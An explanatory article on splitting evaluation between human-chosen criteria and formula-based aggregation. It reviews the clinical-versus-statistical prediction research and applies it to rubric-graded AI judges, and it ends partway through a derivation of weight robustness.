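# Dividing evaluation between human-set criteria and formal aggregation

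## What are the parts of an evaluation, and who can do each?

An evaluation is a judgment of how good something is or how well it is likely to turn out. Employers evaluate applicants, doctors evaluate patients' prospects, examiners evaluate essays, and technology companies evaluate the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nearly all evaluations involve combining several pieces of information into one verdict. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1940s over whether an expert should do this mentally or use a simple formula. The classic statement of the dispute is the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Most research since then has found the formula at least as accurate as the expert.

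The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people, and experts especially, are "much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it". That suggests people should decide what to look for and judge how far it is present, and a formula should combine those judgments. Few practitioners work this way. In *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a survey of clinicians who assess depression, about one in ten reported using a statistical method to reach the final assessment, while 80% weighed the information by experience and judgment. Many developers of AI systems, however, now routinely grade by criteria and formula, though a language model often does the rating and sometimes the combining as well.

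### Four steps

An ordinary hiring decision has four steps. First, someone chooses the criteria, the stated qualities on which applicants will be judged, such as conscientiousness or skill with difficult customers. Second, someone rates each applicant on each criterion. Third, the ratings are combined into a single score or verdict. Finally, someone acts on the verdict by hiring or rejecting the applicant.

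*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) lays out nearly the same sequence, but its vocabulary differs in a way that can easily confuse readers. Personnel psychologists use "criterion" for the result they want to predict, such as later job performance. Below, "outcome" means that result, and "criterion" always means a quality to look for. Meijer and colleagues are right to put the outcome first, because an employer cannot say which criteria matter before deciding whether it wants efficient staff or friendly colleagues.

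Institutions sometimes formally assign the steps to different people. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe an example in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, a prisoner's case went from correctional staff to a parole analyst and then to an interviewer. The interviewer rated the prisoner on four criteria (prognosis under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime, and potential for assault) and made a recommendation. The parole board then made the decision, and it departed from the recommendation only once in 743 decisions. The board formally held the power to decide, but the interviewer's overall judgment, which had no stated rule behind it, nearly always settled the case.

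Acting should be a separate step because it usually means turning a graded score into a choice between distinct options. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, imagine an equation that predicts success in dental school for an applicant whom the dean's committee expects to fail. Using both methods doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the school must either admit or reject the applicant and so act against one of the predictions.

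### Collecting information and combining it

The idea that people might be good at rating but poor at combining information depends on separating the two steps. The psychologist Jack Sawyer did so in a 1966 review, "Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical", which distinguished how evaluators collect information from how they combine it. A person or a mechanical procedure can do either task. A psychologist who forms an impression of a patient from a sheet of test scores is using judgment to combine information that was collected mechanically. When a nurse writes "withdrawn" on a chart, the information is a human judgment, but a formula can still combine it with other information. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, conclude from Sawyer's review and later ones that accuracy depends mainly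 on how evaluators combine information, and much less on how they gather it.

Mechanical combination means merging ratings by a fixed rule that works identically for every case. The ratings themselves can be subjective impressions. Meijer and colleagues write that "the combination rule is mechanical, not the information collection", and they require only that the impressions be expressed as numbers. In an early example from the 1940s, a researcher named Wittman built a scale that combined 30 items by rule to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were as speculative as whether a psychiatrist found the patient's character more "anal" or more "oral" in Freud's sense.

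That example also shows a weakness in the distinction. A psychiatrist who calls someone "more anal than oral" has already combined many observations into one impression. Grove and Meehl wondered whether Wittman's scale would have done better with three separate ratings for the facets of the anal character, and thought nobody could tell without testing it. Dawes and colleagues also concede that it is not always clear where coding ends and integration begins. The same is true for an examiner who must say whether an answer is "medically sound". When a criterion is broad, a person still has to make an overall judgment within it, so how much of the combining the formula does depends on how finely someone has divided the criteria.

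### The weighted sum

Most mechanical combination uses one piece of arithmetic, the normalized weighted sum. Multiply each rating by the weight of its criterion, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here r is a rating, w is a weight, and k is the number of criteria. If every rating is between 0 and 1, the score is too, however many criteria there are.

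Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had pressure in the chest for an hour and asks what to do. A rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, might have three items: the answer tells the person to call an ambulance now (weight 5), explains which symptoms signal danger (weight 3), and uses calm, plain language (weight 1). Answer A explains the symptoms clearly and kindly but suggests seeing a doctor this week. It fails the first criterion and meets the other two, so it scores (5×0 + 3×1 + 1×1) / 9, or 0.44. Answer B is a single brusque line, "Get an ambulance." It meets only the first criterion and scores 5/9, or 0.56. A grader without the rubric could easily give A eight out of ten for being thorough and humane, and give B four.

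B scores higher under the formula, while A makes the better overall impression. Most doctors would presumably prefer B, but it scores higher only because a person gave the ambulance criterion a weight of 5. With unit weights, which count every criterion equally, A would score 0.67 and B 0.33, which matches the grader's preference. A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so an answer that omits the ambulance still scores 0.44. Someone who thinks the omission unforgivable can write a different mechanical rule that gives a zero to any answer that fails that criterion.

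Weights matter less when they are closer to equal. Meijer and colleagues score five invented applicants for a management job on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a biographical questionnaire and an interview. Doubling the weight of the test and the interview swaps the third and fourth applicants but leaves the top two in place. They also illustrate mechanical synthesis, a hybrid they credit to Sawyer, in which the evaluator gives their overall impression a number and the formula includes it as one more rating. In their example, the applicant with the best total gets one of the worst overall impressions and still ranks first after it is added.

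The ratings need a common scale before they can be combined. Dawes gives the example of two graduate school applicants, one with an admission-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw figures would give the grades almost no influence, because serious applicants differed by up to 300 points on the test but by at most one point in their grades. Statisticians therefore standardize the figures, expressing each as a distance from the average in units of its typical spread.

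AI researchers use the same formula with small variations. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the weights already add up to one, so no division is needed. The formula has to be adjusted to handle faults. *RubricRAG* (2026) follows HealthBench, a medical test in which a fault can carry negative points, and divides the total by the positive points alone. Other researchers reword the fault as a virtue ("avoids misinformation") and give an answer that weight if it doesn't have the fault.

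### A formula or a model

Now that language models can judge, "let the machine combine the ratings" can mean two different things. One is applying the formula above, which a person could do by hand. The other is model aggregation, in which a language model receives the answer and the criteria and produces one score by its own internal weighing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where they trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. In what they call explicit aggregation, an AI judge (a language model that rates the output of another model or a person) checked each criterion separately. A program then computed the weighted sum, counting an "essential" criterion as 1.0, an "important" one as 0.7 and an "optional" one as 0.3. In implicit aggregation, the AI judge received the whole list at once, including the labels, and gave the answer a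 single rating from 1 to 10.

Two answers that meet the same criteria must get the same score from the formula, but they may get different scores from the model, which also reads the full text and can respond to a mistake or merit that no criterion mentions. This makes model aggregation hard to classify in the older terms. Kuncel and colleagues define holistic methods as those that combine data by judgment, insight or intuition, rather than by a formula that treats each case the same way, and that description fits a language model fairly well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains Meehl's "mechanical rule" as any well-defined, step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, which also describes a language model. The older studies mostly tested regressions, actuarial tables and simple tallies, so their results do not carry over to a language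 model merely because it also runs on a computer.

A model can also do the rating, regardless of who or what combines the ratings. *LifeSearch* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) for programs that research practical questions and write reports. It uses weights from human annotators, pass-or-fail ratings from an AI judge, and the normalized weighted sum. *Autorubric* (2026) presents software that sends each AI judge a separate request for each criterion, so three judges and ten criteria require thirty requests. This is meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion influences the ratings on the others.

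The criteria don't always come from people. Besides criteria written by experts, *RubricHub* (2026) lists criteria that models write on request, criteria that researchers extract from documents such as academic surveys, and criteria that researchers infer from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, mostly with a reference answer as a guide. They also tested the extreme case, an AI judge that receives a question and an answer but no criteria, and outputs a number from 1 to 10.

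| Evaluation | Who chooses the criteria | Who rates each one | Who or what combines the ratings | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel interview with no scoring rule | The employer or the panel | The panel members | The panel, by discussion | The employer |
| Exam with a rubric | The exam board | A human marker | A formula, usually a sum of points | The exam board, with a pass mark |
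| AI benchmark with a rubric | Often experts, sometimes a model | An AI judge | A formula, usually a weighted sum | Developers and buyers who compare systems |
| Unaided AI judge | Nobody states any | The AI judge, in a single step | The AI judge, in that same step | A developer, or a training program |

The last cell matters because when a training program uses the score as a reward (a number that training pushes the model to increase), no person looks at the individual verdict before it takes effect.

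### Validity and reliability

We can compare these arrangements by their validity, which is how well a score tracks the outcome. Researchers usually report validity as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. At a validity of 0.5, the scores account for a quarter of the variation in outcomes (0.5 squared). In hiring, the outcome comes later and from a separate source, such as a supervisor's report. A chatbot's answer often has no later outcome to measure, so AI researchers use expert opinion instead. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, started with roughly 3,000 medical prompts, paired an answer that practitioners had approved with an altered version of it, and counted how often an AI judge scored the approved one higher. This is reasonable, but it doesn't penalize an AI judge for sharing the experts' blind spots.

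Reliability is how far repeated ratings, or the ratings of different judges, agree. A marker who grades essays by length alone will be very reliable and, unless length is what counts, not valid. Unreliable measurement does pull validity down, however, on the side of the outcome as well as the score. Kuncel and colleagues give an illustration: if the measure of job performance has a reliability of 0.60, an observed validity of 0.30 corresponds to 0.39 against a perfectly reliable measure. (The observed figure is the true one times the square root of the reliability.)

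For pass-or-fail ratings, raw agreement is a poor guide to reliability, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each pass 80 of 100 answers on some criterion and agree on 84 of them. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For ratings with more than two levels, a weighted version penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. *Autorubric* recommends computing kappa separately for each criterion, since this shows which criteria the judges cannot apply consistently. This check isn't possible when judges give only a single overall score.

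The cleanest way to tell whether a step should go to people, formulas or models is to change who does that step and hold the others fixed. Meehl insisted that the expert and the formula work from identical information. Dawes and colleagues explain that when a doctor who has examined the patient beats a formula that had only the chart, the examination may be the reason, and the formula might have won with the same findings as inputs. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applies the same principle to AI grading by keeping the criteria and the rating on each one constant and varying only how the ratings are combined. Even a fair comparison answers a limited question. Recht points out that Meehl's comparisons concern problems with a short list of possible outcomes and score both sides by their average over many cases. Recht argues that this scoring favours statistical rules almost by definition,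 and Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

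## Do experts' ratings predict better when a formula combines them?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn tested this in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant to the severity of the disease, then gave an overall severity rating. All the patients had died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how many months each had survived.

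Dawes reports that the pathologists' overall severity ratings had virtually zero correlation with survival, and that some correlations ran in the wrong direction, with patients rated as more severely ill living slightly longer. Einhorn then combined the nine separate ratings by multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of known outcomes. The combined score did predict survival, in a relation that Dawes and colleagues call modest but statistically significant. The pathologists' separate ratings evidently contained predictive information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

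Part of the formula's advantage came from the survival records. Regression could use them to identify which of the nine features mattered, whereas the pathologists had to rely on what they already believed. Einhorn also asked the pathologists about severity, which is not quite the same as how long a patient has left. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) calculated how accuracy would change if a model of the judge (a formula fitted to a pathologist's own overall ratings) replaced the pathologist. The change was negligible, at −0.01, so applying a fixed rule did not help by itself here. The gain came from weights based on how long patients had lived, which a hospital without such records could not have calculated.

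### Meehl's ground rules

In his 1954 book, Meehl set two rules for comparing experts with formulas. The experts and the formula should have the same information, and the formula should get no credit for overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in one sample.

The first rule matters because, if the expert and the formula have different information, a study may compare that information instead of how each combines it. Dawes and colleagues found that researchers had often broken this rule, nearly always in the expert's favour. In most studies, the expert had either the same information as the formula or more. They found none in which the formula had everything the expert had plus more. This makes the results easier to interpret when the formula does better, because it did so with no more information than the expert. Einhorn's pathologists may also have had extra information, since they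 could see features of the slides that none of the nine ratings covered.

The second rule matters because regression fits weights to chance patterns as well as real ones. The multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between the weighted sum and the outcome. With k criteria and n cases, pure noise produces an R² of about k/(n − 1) in the sample used to set the weights. A weighted sum of nine meaningless ratings would therefore appear to correlate with survival at about 0.43 in a sample of 50 patients, and at about 0.22 in a sample of 193. When experts give their verdicts before anyone knows the outcomes, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes is not inflated in this way.

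A standard correction, the Wherry-Lord formula, subtracts the chance level and rescales what is left:

corrected R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

Suppose nine ratings have a multiple correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. Correcting for overfitting lowers this to 0.46 if the weights were fitted to 193 patients, and to 0.29 if they were fitted to 50. Researchers can also test the formula on new cases, as Einhorn did, or use a sample large enough to make overfitting negligible. Unit weights avoid the problem because they aren't fitted to the outcomes. According to Dawes and colleagues, most researchers in the field have taken one of these precautions.

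### Parole and graduate admissions

In two of the best-known comparisons, unlike Einhorn's, the formula combined recorded facts instead of the experts' ratings. One is the Pennsylvania parole study, in which the board nearly always followed the interviewer's recommendation. The board granted parole in about 85% of the 743 cases, and the researchers tracked the parolees for a year. About a quarter failed, for instance by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their release. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the interviewers' four ratings correlated with these outcomes at more than 0.06. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rules broken in the past year) correlated at 0.22. That is also weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation, but the interviewers did worse even though they had access to such background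 facts.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people are good at rating but bad at combining ratings, because here the ratings were poor. A weighted sum of four ratings that each have almost no relation to the outcome is unlikely to predict it much better. The ratings may have been poor partly because "prognosis under supervision" and "risk of future crime" are forecasts rather than observations, and to make them an interviewer has to combine the whole file mentally. The rating of assaultive potential did somewhat better on a narrower question, correlating at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime among parolees convicted of new offences. A yes or no on past heroin use correlated at 0.45. The researchers could follow only prisoners whom the board had released, which probably lowered the ratings' correlations a little, since interviewers had recommended nearly all of those prisoners.

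The other comparison is Dawes's own study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the psychology faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). A formula that used the student's admission-test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college correlated at 0.38 with these ratings on fresh cases. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19, but Dawes could calculate this for only 23 of the students because the committee had kept changing its rating scale. The 95% confidence interval for the committee's correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so this study alone cannot establish that the committee did worse than the formula.

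The department got more practical use out of a second finding, that a cutoff on the statistical score would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The following year Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff. He then secretly included some applicants below it who had particular strengths that their grades and test scores did not reflect. Dawes and colleagues recount that no one on the committee noticed, and that no one rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. The formula could evidently predict the committee's rejections, but this doesn't show that the rejections were right, because applicants who never enrolled have no later faculty ratings to compare.

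In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, bank loan officers chose their own criteria but predicted bankruptcy less accurately than statistical models using financial data. The 43 officers asked for five financial ratios and used them to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models reached 82%, but they came from other researchers' earlier work, so the comparison is looser than Einhorn's.

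### How often the formula does better

Individual studies like these can mislead, but there are many of them. Meehl wrote in 1986 that some 90 investigations had covered predictions of everything from football results to liver disease, and that hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in the clinician's favour. By 1993 Dawes and colleagues put the number close to 140. They acknowledged some exceptions, particularly in medicine, where the doctors had usually examined the patients themselves.

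In the meta-analysis *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate.

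Meehl's tally and these percentages seem different but are compatible. Experts seldom do clearly better than a formula, but they often do about as well. Even then, there can be a reason to use the formula if it costs less than an expert's time. Kaufmann and Wittmann warn that findings from medicine and psychology need not apply to fields such as weather or stock prices. The meta-analysis also pooled formulas that used many kinds of data, so its average does not separate out formulas that combine experts' ratings.

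### Hiring and university admissions

For hiring and admissions, the main source is the 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues. They searched for studies up to 2008 and found 17, with 25 separate samples. Each study had to compare a formula with human judgment in predicting the same outcome from the same data. The formula could not have information the expert lacked, though the expert often had extra information. They also left out formulas built by picking predictors after seeing which ones worked.

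The table gives the average correlations with each outcome. The three columns for the formula treat overfitting differently. The first does not correct for it. The second estimates how well the formula would predict with ideal weights, which an employer could approach by refining its weights over many years. The third estimates how well weights from one sample would predict outcomes for a new group of people.

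| Outcome | Samples | Judgment | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

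Kuncel and colleagues emphasize the middle figures, on which the formula improves the prediction of job performance by more than 50% (a validity of 0.44 against 0.28). Under the strictest correction the improvement is still large, at about 43%. It is more modest in absolute terms. A coin toss would pick the better worker from two randomly chosen applicants 50% of the time. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, choosing the higher scorer would succeed about 59% of the time at a validity of 0.28 and about 65% at 0.44. That difference probably should matter to an employer who hires thousands of people, though one who hires a single person may never notice it.

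Before any correction for overfitting, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The largest comparison within one study covered 3,246 people and came from wartime research on US Navy personnel, published in 1947. Their scores on cognitive ability tests had a correlation of 0.50 with academic achievement. The correlation was 0.41 for the predictions of interviewers who could see the predictor scores and also met the candidates.

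The one exception is a 1964 study of success in graduate school, in which faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with the outcome and the formula at 0.54. The study had only 38 students, and the faculty had a measure of achievement that the formula lacked. It largely explains why judgment and formula appear to tie in the last row of the table. Without it, the average for judgment falls from 0.46 to about 0.38, while the uncorrected average for the formula barely moves. The row also lumps together faculty evaluations, performance in comprehensive exams and completion of a degree.

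The tie on advancement at work has a different cause: four of the five samples used regression weights, some estimated from very few people. In one sample of 35 Black women from a 1974 dissertation, the formula's uncorrected correlation with potential for advancement was 0.82, and much of that was probably overfitting. The strict correction rightly lowers the correlations for such formulas. But an employer with little data does not have to estimate weights from it. In the fifth sample, of 270 people, unit weights gave a correlation of 0.37, against 0.23 for judgment, and those figures need no correction. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that small employers could also take weights from published research or average the opinions of several experts.

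There are other reasons for caution about the exact sizes. Seventeen studies is not many for such a common practice, and only two samples support the figures on job training. Unpublished studies might change the averages. Kuncel and colleagues also lacked the data to correct for unreliable measures of performance, or for studies usually being able to follow only the applicants who were selected. Both problems lower correlations, so the true validities are probably higher for both methods. Kuncel and colleagues expect the gap between the methods to be wider too.

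### Better experts and later reviews

The hiring studies offer little support for the objection that the research used the wrong experts. The judges knew the jobs and the organizations, and they often had extensive information about the applicants. Dawes noticed that psychologists tend to raise this objection. They take a formula's low correlation as proof that formulas don't work, but the expert's even lower correlation as proof that someone should have found a better expert.

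Later reviews have not found that expertise removes the gap in accuracy between judges and formulas either. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, pooled studies, mostly from the laboratory, in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information. Expert judges had an average accuracy of 0.49, while the best-fitting weighted sum of the same information reached 0.74. For novices the figures were 0.56 and 0.81, which is the same gap of 0.25. However, experts and novices faced different tasks. Overfitting also inflated the accuracy of the weighted sums, so the real gap must be smaller in both groups.

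Kaufmann and Wittmann restricted their meta-analysis to realistic tasks and found 35 studies. They compared judges with models of the same judges, which is a harder test for the formula because its weights come from the expert rather than the outcomes. The models were still more accurate overall. Their advantage was larger when the outcome was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy, than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judge was an expert. Individual results varied widely. One model improved on nuclear medicine physicians by 0.07 when they estimated the chance of coronary artery disease, but another did worse by 0.05 than general practitioners who were deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant.

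Meijer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, in hiring and education, mechanical combination "matches or outperforms" holistic combination. That is a fair description of the evidence, though in some cases mechanical combination only matches holistic combination.

### When the formula uses the experts' own ratings

Much of this evidence concerns test scores and school grades, which the experts in the study did not have to supply. In hiring, the nearest equivalent to Einhorn's design is the assessment center, where assessors watch candidates perform simulated job tasks and rate them. The assessors then agree on an overall rating, or each gives one. A formula can combine the separate ratings instead.

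Two studies in the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of having a formula, rather than the experts, combine the experts' ratings. In Walter Borman's 1982 study, which followed 47 military recruiters through training, an equally weighted combination of ratings from structured interviews and assessment exercises correlated at 0.39 with their performance, against 0.30 for the assessors' judgment. In Rob Feltham's 1988 study of 141 candidates, unit-weighted exercise scores correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, and a similar combination that included peer nominations correlated at 0.28 with performance in training. The assessors decided as a group and also had cognitive test results, but their verdicts correlated at only 0.16 and 0.11 with the same two outcomes.

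The gap of 0.09 in Borman's sample of 47 people could easily be chance, but it is more persuasive alongside the other comparisons that used unit weights. The meta-analysis included eight of these, counting Borman's one and Feltham's two, and the formula predicted better in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17. Overfitting can't explain that, because none of the weights were derived from the outcomes. However, the eight comparisons involve only six groups of people, and the data for four of those groups were unpublished. Some of the formulas included test scores as well as assessors' ratings.

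Results are less consistent when the weights are fitted. In a 1984 study of 208 people at a management assessment center, regression reached 0.39 and the psychologists' own ratings reached 0.37, a difference that a correction for overfitting could easily erase. A much larger comparison uses two other meta-analyses. In one, a formula that combined assessors' ratings on separate dimensions had a validity of 0.45. In the other, which covered more than 12,000 people, the assessors' overall ratings had a validity of 0.37. Kuncel and colleagues included this comparison as a partial exception to their own rules, because the assessors in the second meta-analysis may not have had the same information as the formula in the first.

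*Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) provides a more direct test, though it is not among the 17 studies. Its data came from a large database of structured interviews that also recorded a relevant outcome. Mechanically combining interviewers' ratings on several dimensions was more accurate than relying on a global judgment, as in Einhorn's study, but using both was more accurate still. The global judgment apparently captured something the separate ratings missed, or at least helped to cancel out their errors. Mechanical synthesis, the hybrid that Meijer and colleagues credit to Sawyer, would let an employer keep that benefit without returning the final decision to the interviewer.

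## Why can a simple formula beat the expert it is built from?

An employer with no record of how past hires turned out can still fit a formula to an expert's verdicts and use this model of the judge in the expert's place. Dawes traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US Vice-President, suggested using linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind". In many studies, such models have predicted better than the experts whose verdicts they were fitted to.

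Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, attributed the formula's advantage to human unreliability. Clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they sometimes give different verdicts on identical cases. That variation has nothing to do with the patient and can only lower accuracy. A formula fitted to many verdicts captures how much weight the clinician usually gives each piece of information and drops most of the variation. It also drops anything the clinician knew that a weighted sum cannot express, so it beats the clinician only if removing the variation improves accuracy more than losing that knowledge reduces it.

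### The lens model

Psychologists compare the two losses with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. The judge looks at the outcome through a "lens" of criteria. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the ratings to the outcomes and another to the judge's verdicts. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker showed how the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between verdicts and outcomes, breaks down:

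accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the outcomes and their best-fitting weighted sum, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the criteria. Rs is the same correlation for the judge's verdicts, and it is high if they stick closely to one set of weights. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is high if the judge's weights resemble the right ones. C is the correlation between what remains of the outcomes and of the verdicts after subtracting their weighted sums. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from their usual weights in the right direction, perhaps because they noticed an informative combination of symptoms or something that is not among the criteria.

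Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The model of the judge has the same G but follows its weights exactly, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The judge loses 0.16 in accuracy through inconsistency alone. The equation multiplies C by 0.8 × 0.71 here, so the judge would beat the model only if C were above about 0.28.

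### How much experts know that the formula misses

Goldberg tested this on data from Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge, from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The data suited the test because clinicians at the time believed the answer lay in patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. The typical clinician's judgments correlated at 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model of a clinician reached 0.31. Rs averaged 0.77 and C only 0.08. By the lens equation, inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's correlation by about 0.07, and knowledge outside the formula raised it by about 0.05.

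The gain was small, but 86% of the clinicians did worse than the model built from their own judgments. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

Across many more tasks, C is usually small. The 2007 working paper of *Determinants of linear judgment* covers 259 tasks and reports averages of 0.80 for Rs, 0.81 for G and 0.05 for C. Judges averaged 0.55 and their models 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero in the many laboratory studies that did not report it. This is reasonable for artificial tasks, but it makes the average C a poor guide to professional work.

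In the 27 tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17 and the model's advantage fell to just 0.01. Inconsistency therefore explains very little of the gap between these experts and the best-fitting weighted sum, as with Einhorn's pathologists. Most of the gap comes from the weights, since G was only 0.68, although overfitting exaggerates their contribution.

The model's advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the values of the criteria themselves (0.05) than when the researchers supplied them (0.10). When an evaluation is divided between human raters and a formula, the raters usually have to work out these values themselves. Judges who do so may be using details that nobody wrote down, which would show up as a higher C. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement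 error, so their estimates of how much results vary between studies may be inaccurate.

Even a single study can be hard to interpret. Libby found that 77% of his bank loan officers predicted bankruptcy better than models of themselves. In 1979, Dawes called this the only published exception he knew of to the finding that such models beat the experts they are built from. But many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and a few extreme values can distort a weighted sum. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers. Dawes also pointed out that one ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average officer did.

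### Random weights

If a model of the judge works because it captures the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 with data from five studies. They gave every criterion the correct sign, so that a higher rating always counted in the right direction, and then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study.

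In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) did something similar with hiring data. Psychologists with doctorates had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then overall. The outcome was a supervisor's later rating of job performance. The table's first five rows come from Dawes and the last three from Yu and Kuncel. All figures are correlations with the outcome.

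| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
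| Laboratory task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Managers, company A | 0.17 | – | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Managers, company B, 1980s | 0.16 | – | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Managers, company B, 1990s | 0.13 | – | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In Dawes's five studies, the judges' own weights did better than random ones twice and worse three times. Equal weights did better than the judges' weights in all five. The judges evidently knew whether each criterion should raise or lower the score, but their sense of relative importance added little.

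Overfitting inflates the last column. On fresh cases, regression reached 0.57 for the student grades and 0.38 for the faculty ratings, both below the figures for equal weights. The previous section's correction for overfitting lowers the figures for Yu and Kuncel's fitted weights to about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27, which are not far from those for equal weights.

In a second simulation, Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for every candidate, and accuracy fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12 in the three samples. The experts in company B did hardly better, at 0.16 and 0.13. Yu and Kuncel conclude that experts' inconsistency drastically damages their accuracy. However, between 23 and 30 psychologists divided the candidates among them in each sample, so some of the inconsistency may come from assessors who each had a steady but different view of what makes a good manager. Using one formula for every candidate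 removes both these differences between assessors and the inconsistency within each assessor's own judgments.

### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose the right weights for three criteria are 5, 3 and 1, and an evaluator uses equal weights instead. If the criteria are standardized and uncorrelated, the covariance of the two totals is the sum of the products of their weights, 5×1 + 3×1 + 1×1, or 9. The variance of each total is the sum of its squared weights, which is 35 for one and 3 for the other. The correlation between the totals is therefore:

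9 / √(35 × 3) = 0.88

Criteria usually overlap, which brings the totals closer. If every pair of criteria correlates at 0.5, the covariance rises to 18 and the variances to 58 and 6, so the correlation is 18 / √(58 × 6), or 0.96. With k criteria that all correlate at r, the general formula is:

correlation = Σw·√(1 + (k − 1)r) / √(k·[(1 − r)·Σw² + r·(Σw)²])

Here Σw is the sum of the weights and Σw² the sum of their squares.

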